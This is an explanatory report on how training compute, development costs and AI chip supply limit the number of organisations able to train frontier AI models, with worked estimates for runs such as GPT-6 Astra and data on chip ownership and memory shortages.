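# Who Can Train Frontier AI: How Compute, Chips and Electricity Limit the Number of Leading Developers

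## What counts as a frontier model, and how training compute is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Only a few organisations train such models from scratch. Training one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and a great deal of money, and an organisation that lacks any of these cannot do it. The number of organisations that can affects competition, and it affects regulation because a government can inspect five developers far more easily than fifty.

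Two disclosures from late 2026 seem to imply different requirements for training a model as good as the best. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. A hundred thousand chips of an older type than OpenAI's could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than six weeks.

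Whether these two statements really conflict depends on what "frontier" means and on what goes into the count of operations.

### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, which software has cut into word fragments called tokens. Developers track this stage by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and does not affect pretraining loss. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the parameters according to how well each attempt went. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

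Running a finished model for users is called inference. Inference needs the same kinds of chips as training, so the two compete for them, but inference does not count as training compute. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. A company that adapts one of these open-weight models may end up with a very good product, but it has not shown that it could have trained the model itself.

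### Three meanings of "frontier"

People use "frontier" for the most capable models, for models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest run, and for models above a fixed legal threshold.

Frontier models can be defined by capability, which is what users care about. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Nobody counts only the record holder as a frontier developer, so the number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a developer may fall. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a margin of 14 points includes developers up to roughly a year behind. Epoch AI's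 *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers on similar grounds, although they have less compute than the American ones.

Under the second meaning, the threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. In its work on trends, Epoch AI treats a language model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released.

Legal thresholds for training compute are fixed. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

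The number of frontier developers depends heavily on the cutoff. A list of large models that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers, including Huawei, the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also met that threshold. The largest model was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP. Five developers had a model within a factor of ten of that: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only xAI and Anthropic had a model above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch marked the estimate for Anthropic's model as speculative.

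Ranking models by training compute does not give the same order as ranking them by capability. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth made the group of five, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that it did not clearly beat rivals trained with less compute. According to the same article, until about September 2024 developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. New reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute, by Epoch's rough estimate. OpenAI focused on post-training, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though its final training run was probably smaller.

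Kaplan's figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show the gap. GPT-4.5 had a pretraining loss of 0.876, better than the 0.902 of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but it scored only 137 on Anthropic's in-house version of the capabilities index, while o3 scored 149. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and didn't start improving again until GPT-5.3. Most of the improvement users noticed in between came from later stages of training.

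This complicates laws that rely on compute thresholds. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own can miss capable models, and Anthropic, which backed that figure as a starting point in California, has asked for 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

The first formula starts from the model:

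pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When the model makes its prediction for each token, it uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch's list.

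Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion per token. It was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.0×10^24 FLOP. Using all 236 billion parameters would give a figure more than eleven times as high and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

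The second formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run actually achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so the share is well below one. Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, with a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second each. At 30% utilisation over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) they perform

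100,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.30 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 2.3×10^26 FLOP.

Such a run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in chip rental and draw somewhere around 150 megawatts.

The estimate depends on the assumed utilisation and numerical precision. At 40% utilisation, the same chips reach 3.1×10^26 operations. The peak speed above is for 16-bit arithmetic, but an H100 runs twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers. A developer training in 8-bit at the original utilisation would therefore get 4.6×10^26 operations from the same chips in the same three months. Two estimates of the same run can easily differ by a factor of three even if they assume the same number of chips.

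Under the formula, a small developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, but this is practical only up to a point. With 10,000 H100s, the example run would take 900 days. A rival that started two years later, with better chips and algorithms, would finish at about the same time with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that training runs stop being worthwhile beyond about 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14 months. Finishing the example run in nine months would still require about 33,000 H100s.

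The second formula suits reinforcement learning better than the first, whose factor of six leaves out the compute the model uses to generate attempts before learning from them. Other boundaries are a matter of convention. "Training compute" usually means only the final training run, excluding earlier experiments. Epoch raises, but does not settle, the question of whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote its training data.

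### H100-equivalents

Developers own chips from several makers and years. To add them up, Epoch AI takes the peak speed of each type of chip in 8-bit arithmetic, divides it by that of an H100, and multiplies the result by the number of chips of that type. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed. This makes it a reasonable guide for pretraining, which is mostly arithmetic, but a poor one for generating text, where a chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory and memory speed is often the limit. Epoch has built a separate index for text generation, which covers memory and the links between chips. The Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the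 older H200 on this index, but only about two and a half times its peak 8-bit speed. The factor of eight comes from a model, and when Epoch checked it on a real system, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Still, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts one year's growth in the capacity of all AI chips sold worldwide at 4.6 times by the new index, against 2.6 times by computing speed. The H100-equivalent's weakness also affects training, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text.

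A count of H100-equivalents also leaves out networking. During pretraining, the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters, so a fleet scattered over several sites can train more slowly than a single cluster with the same number of H100-equivalents. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that in late 2025 only xAI's site in Memphis seemed large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP, and that other companies would have had to use less efficient training across several data centres.

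### How fast the largest runs have grown

The compute used to train frontier language models, meaning those with the largest training runs, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four to six times a year. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is around ten-thousandfold.

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips at once, buying faster chips and training for longer. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites Epoch's split for models since 2018: each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.7, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Together these multiply to about 3.6, which is less than the headline figure of five. The split covers a longer period than the headline figure, so it is better evidence of the relative importance of the three causes than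 of total growth.

Run length, one of the three, is nearing its limit. If training runs keep lengthening at their recent pace, Epoch's central estimate is that they will reach the economic limit of about nine months in 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. After that, a developer that wants to keep its training compute growing at the same rate will have to add chips faster than before, and chips are what smaller developers find hardest to get.

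### What is known about the models of 2026

Very little is known directly about how much compute the newest frontier models used in training. In July 2026 the largest run that Epoch could document was still Grok 4, a model from 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would have been much bigger by then. Growth may have slowed, but the companies had also stopped publishing the figures needed to check. When a developer keeps a model's parameters, tokens and chips secret, Epoch can estimate training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It does not do this for reasoning models, which now include all the leading models.

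Outsiders therefore estimated training compute from chip supply. *My picture of the present in AI* assumed that a leading company could give 300 megawatts to a single run, enough to power 200,000 H100s. Three months of 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation would then come to 1.3×10^27 FLOP, and the paper concluded that about 10^27 seemed reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos and for the OpenAI model codenamed Spud. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure for Mythos from Anthropic's overall compute, in a remark he labelled as speculation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes him, adds that 10^27 is also about where Epoch's long-run trend would lead. None of these figures came from the run itself, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

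McCandlish's disclosure in December lowered some of the guesses. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), it covers "most" of the year's Claude models and includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes on the forum LessWrong, replied there that Mythos and Fable may well be among the exceptions. But he halved his estimate of the hardware behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and for the first Fable 5 he now reasoned from a figure of 3×10^26 in 16-bit arithmetic.

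Little is public about GPT-6 Astra's training compute beyond a chip count. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the model was trained on 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At the utilisation and duration in the example above, they would perform 5.8×10^26 FLOP. Half the time would give 2.9×10^26, and 8-bit arithmetic over the full 90 days would give 1.2×10^27. OpenAI has published nothing that would narrow this range, and its president, Greg Brockman, declined to discuss the model's size or architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

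The two disclosures are compatible because OpenAI described its largest run, while Anthropic described most of its models but perhaps not its biggest. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a model that advances the frontier, the final run needs about 43,000 H100s for three months, a much lower bar than Astra's. A newcomer with 43,000 H100s would still not match Anthropic's model. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. Developers find such algorithms through experiments, which use compute beyond that of the final run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

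## What it costs to develop a frontier model

The cost of a model can mean the cost of its final training run or everything the developer spent to produce it. Most published estimates cover only the final run, because outsiders can work out its cost from the chips used and how long they ran. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs accounted for only about a tenth of spending on computing for research and training.

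### The price of one run

The example run in the previous section kept 100,000 H100s busy for 90 days:

100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 million chip-hours

At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs $540 million. Rents rose during 2026. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* gives a price of $1.70 an hour for one-year contracts in October 2025, at which the same run would cost about $370 million. A year later, IntuitionLabs found a price of $3.99 on the cloud company Lambda's price list, which would raise the cost to $860 million.

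A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value as newer ones come out. The usual method, from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), calculates the cost of a training run as the value the hardware loses during the run plus the cost of electricity.

A server with eight H100s costs $300,000 to $460,000, according to IntuitionLabs. At $380,000 per server, each chip costs $47,500. Cottier and colleagues add 23% for the network that connects the servers, which brings the price to about $58,000 per chip, or $5.8 billion for 100,000 chips.

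They then assume that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value each year, in line with the rate at which newer chips offer more computing per dollar. After one year a chip keeps 10^−0.14 of its value, or about 72%. For a short run the loss is approximately

purchase price × 0.14 × ln 10 × (days ÷ 365)

which for 90 days comes to 8% of the purchase price, or $460 million.

Electricity adds little to the cost. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. In an estimate for xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI roughly doubles that figure to allow for other equipment, adds 20% for cooling and power conversion, and then takes three quarters of the result because hardware rarely draws its maximum power. On those assumptions, the example run uses about 276 gigawatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $28 million, bringing the total cost of the run on owned hardware to about $490 million.

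The owner pays $2.28 per chip-hour and the renter pays $2.50. The rent has to cover the provider's buildings, staff, borrowing costs, idle hours and profit. The owner's figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out buildings and interest. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. The owner's figure also depends on when the developer bought the chips. If it bought them a year before the run, they have lost 28% of their value by then, and the cost of the run falls to about $360 million.

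For models released up to the end of 2023, Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as those based on depreciation and electricity. They had to use cloud companies' public price lists, while the developers mostly owned their chips or had negotiated private rates. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million by either method. Both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch inferred from xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement supports the price per hour but not the number of chip-hours.

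Neither method shows how much money a developer needs at the start. The owner in the example needs $5.8 billion, although the run is costed at $490 million. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million and the final run $40 million. Counting only 8% of the hardware's price towards a run makes sense if the developer can use the chips for other work during the rest of their life. Renting involves a similar commitment if the provider requires a one-year contract. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, 100,000 chips would cost $2.1 billion for the year, whether or not the developer used them after the first 90 days.

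### The 2024 study and its forecast

Cottier and colleagues applied their method to 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead gave a growth rate of 2.5 times a year. The cost estimates were least certain for models trained on TPUs, Google's own chips, because Google does not sell them and their production cost had to be estimated. Without those models, growth was close to three times a year.

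*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), the study's summary, breaks down the estimated cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including experiments and researchers' pay. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. A later revision of the paper lowered the top of the hardware range to 64%.

The staff share is the least certain of these numbers. The researchers counted the people credited in each model's technical report, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra, and guessed how much of their time each person had spent on the model. For most models the median guess was 20% of a full-time job, at a median cost of $330,000 a year. Much of that cost was equity (company shares). Without equity, the staff share falls to between 19% and 33%.

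They also had to guess how much compute went into experiments. Based on evidence from GPT-3, two other language models and Meta's infrastructure, they assumed that development as a whole used 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run. Later evidence suggests that this range was too low, at least for the years that followed.

The study is best known for forecasting that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4 times a year. That date is now a few weeks away. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the highest training cost in Epoch's database was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That is about $400 million, whereas the trend would have reached $740 million by then.

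But the record in the database dates from July 2025, when Grok 4 came out ahead of the trend, and Epoch has not been able to document a larger run since. GPT-6 Astra may well have cost more. If OpenAI used its 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips for 90 days, the run would cost between $460 million and $1.3 billion at the rents of $2.12 to $6.04 an hour that IntuitionLabs reports for the B200, a chip of the same generation. At list prices for complete racks of Grace Blackwell chips, the cost would exceed $2 billion, though a customer of OpenAI's size presumably pays much less. So the forecast looks about right and may already have come true, but no developer has published a cost figure that would confirm it.

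In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, cost about half that, slightly less than Grok 4.

### The final run is the smaller part of the bill

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with all spending on R&D compute, which covers research and training but not serving users. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, they accounted for 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai).

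OpenAI's total and the share that went to final runs are both estimates. Epoch AI took the 2024 total from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September of that year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Epoch assumed that this meant two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Final runs would be a small share of the total under other readings too. The share would be about 7% of $7 billion if the period was four years, and 12% if OpenAI spent only the $1 billion.

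Most of the roughly $500 million for final runs went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai are firmer, because both companies had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu took a year of spending at each and matched it with the models that the company released in a year starting one quarter later, since a developer pays for a model's computing some months before the release. They converted each model's training compute into dollars:

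cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They assumed training on H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, with 15–35% utilisation in pretraining and less in reinforcement learning. They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any undisclosed training compute.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost is uncertain by a factor of ten. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes the research for those models. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3%, because its disclosed total includes computing services from other companies but not hardware it owns.

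Three companies are a small sample, but they are very different from one another, and it would be surprising if all three estimates were wrong by enough to make the final training run the larger part of the cost. However, spending was growing fast, and some of each year's research went into models that came out more than a quarter later. Comparing a year's research with that year's models makes the final runs look like a smaller share of the cost than they would over a model's whole history.

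### Where the rest of the computing goes

Before a long training run, a developer tests changes to the model's design, data and training method on smaller models. It tests the promising changes again at larger scale, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Some large runs fail or produce a model that the developer never releases.

Suppose a developer runs 200 tests with 1% of the final run's compute each, then 20 larger tests with 10% each. Together they take four times as much compute as the final run. Add one full-size run that the company abandons, and the final run is one sixth of all the operations. Denain and Wu expect experiments to achieve lower utilisation than a final run, because chips sit idle between experiments and while engineers look for errors. If the tests in this example achieve half the final run's utilisation, they cost twice as much per operation,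 and the final run accounts for only a tenth of the spending, despite being a sixth of the operations. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer can arrive at OpenAI's ratio without any single test being expensive.

Generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, also adds to the cost, as does reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning that shapes the released model counts as part of its final run, while earlier trials count as research. At the middle of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, an operation in reinforcement learning costs about twice as much as one in pretraining, because generating attempts uses the chips less efficiently.

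GPT-5 shows how a final training run can get cheaper while development gets more expensive. For illustration, Epoch AI supposed that new reinforcement learning methods cut the cost of matching GPT-4.5 from $202 million to $22 million. But OpenAI had to work out how to use those methods, and testing them on a larger model takes more time and computing power. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models had been better at coding for some time. Epoch thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up the new methods as far as it could on a smaller model, instead of applying them to one the size of GPT-4.5.

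OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Later figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that the 2025 total was around $8 billion, close to the projection. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and it split its 2025 computing about evenly between R&D and serving users.

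### Compute against staff

Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three developers, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

MiniMax spent three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Z.ai two and a half times as much. Anthropic's ratio is at least 1.4 and must be higher, because Epoch could not separate staff from other costs. The Anthropic figures come from reports in *The Information* about the company's projections near the end of the year. The Chinese figures come from stock exchange filings, but they are not entirely consistent either. MiniMax's $142 million for nine months is slightly more than the $141 million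 that Denain and Wu give for a full year including those months.

These companies seem to spend a smaller share on staff than the developers in the 2024 study did. Staff accounted for 25% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax, 28% at Z.ai and at most 41% at Anthropic. The 2024 range was 29–49%, but it covered only researchers, while the newer figures include all employees. The 2024 study may have overstated the staff share by assuming too little compute for experiments, which would explain part of the difference.

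The distinction between staff and computing costs is also becoming less clear, because when a coding agent does a programmer's work, the cost moves from the payroll to the computing bill. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows how fast development costs have grown. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, after subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and a generous allowance for free users. The same calculation gives $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025.

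### The price of entry

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $230 million at $2.50 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than this. Many companies and most governments could afford such a run, but Anthropic spent at least 25 times as much on training, research and internal use in six months.

A company that follows the leaders may not need to spend nearly that much. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from others can get similar results for a fraction of the original cost. Final runs should then take up a larger share of followers' computing. That may be true of MiniMax, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Although both companies could learn from the leaders, they still spent more than three quarters of their R&D compute budgets on other work. The low training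 cost that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for one of its models covered only the final run.

A developer must therefore fund a continuing research programme, and the cost depends on how close to the frontier it wants to be. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between $100 million and $250 million a year on R&D compute, plus staff costs, and neither led the field. Anthropic, which was competing for the lead, spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. A newcomer would need about $12 billion a year, excluding staff costs, to match Anthropic's rate of spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

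## The supply of AI chips and who can get them

Even a developer with $12 billion a year to spend on computing may be unable to get the chips it needs, because manufacturers could not meet demand in late 2026. Long-term contracts with large buyers already cover much of the output for 2027.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. It prints many copies of a design onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced dies require.

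A logic die also needs a constant supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the logic dies and the memory stacks, so TSMC mounts both side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025, up from half at the start of 2024.

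Nvidia, or a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, then builds the finished chips into servers. Most of Nvidia's Blackwell chips go into racks of 72. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million for a rack of the original version.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before it ships. Installing the chips in a data centre may take another one or two quarters. So even if no supplier has a queue, seven to ten months pass between making a logic die and using it.

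### Which step limits output

In March 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much of the world's supply of each chip component went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025. It calculated the wafers, memory and packaging they used from their chip sales and the specifications of each chip. It estimated that the four companies used over 90% of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Most of the other advanced logic dies went into phones, computers and network equipment.

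An AI chip designer that needed more logic dies could outbid a phone maker for them. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had almost no buyers outside AI to outbid, so AI chip output could grow only as fast as suppliers added capacity. Packaging was the tighter limit in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory became the main limit during 2025, as TSMC expanded its packaging lines and new chips came with much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

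Logic dies became much scarcer in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) explains that all the main AI chip families were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which had until then mostly served phones and computers. The paper expected AI to use just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving fewer wafers to divert from phone makers. Diverting 5% of the phone makers' 2026 wafers to AI would yield only about 100,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and diverting 25% about 700,000, if there was enough memory and packaging for them.

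TSMC can't expand production quickly, because it has to build cleanrooms before it can install more machines. Its second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and new 3-nanometre factories in Japan and southern Taiwan should follow in 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

Memory still looks like the tightest constraint in late 2026. According to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), Samsung has already allocated all of its 2027 production of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and expects shortages to last into 2028. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). Analysts cited in Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* expect supply to cover about 60% of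 HBM demand at the end of 2027.

Part of the problem is that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that manufacturers earn about as much from it as from HBM, which gives them less reason to switch production to HBM.

Nvidia's purchases are better evidence of a memory shortage than memory companies' forecasts. Those forecasts deserve some suspicion because the companies gain from talk of a shortage, and Samsung's operating profit rose 783% in a year. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the latest increase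 mainly to multi-year memory contracts, which it probably would not have signed if it expected memory to be easy to buy in 2028.

Chip packaging capacity is less scarce than it was, but still not plentiful. Intel now offers an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but Nvidia is still paying to expand capacity elsewhere. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor alone.

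### How many chips there are and who owns them

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were already running, allowing one or two quarters for installation. The number of physical chips was coincidentally also about 20 million, as some were much slower than an H100 and others much faster.

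These totals are estimates, mostly worked out from revenue and prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges in which the top figure is typically about twice the bottom one. The estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in March 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for one Amazon chip, Trainium2, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after taking account of figures from the company.

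The AI chip capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips began. About 4 million H100-equivalents were sold in the last quarter of 2025. If the trend held, sales in 2026 would come to about 30 million, bringing the total to roughly 50 million. The largest training runs have historically grown about fivefold a year, so if both trends continued, each record run would need a larger share of the world's chips than the last.

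For now that share is small. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example are 0.5% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025. But a few companies own most of the rest, which makes it difficult for newcomers. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

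Much of the remainder probably belongs to neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that buy AI chips and rent them out. A developer doesn't need to own chips if it can find an owner with some to spare. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google and Amazon reduce their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips. Google does the overall design of its TPUs. Broadcom, a chip company, turns this into a detailed physical design, orders production from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google.

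The main attraction of custom chips is their lower price. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for $40,000. Epoch puts Broadcom's margin on TPUs at 50–65%, so a chip with the same production cost would sell for $20,000 to $29,000. Google also has to pay for its own design work, but it can spread that cost over a very large number of chips.

Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was twice the capacity shipped in the previous quarter. If total sales followed the trend above, TPUs made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity sold worldwide in those three months.

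By October 2025, about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running for Anthropic at a site in Indiana, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The newer Trainium3 has about 1.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 and roughly half that of a Blackwell chip. Amazon can match Blackwell's total speed by installing more chips, but it then needs more servers and network links.

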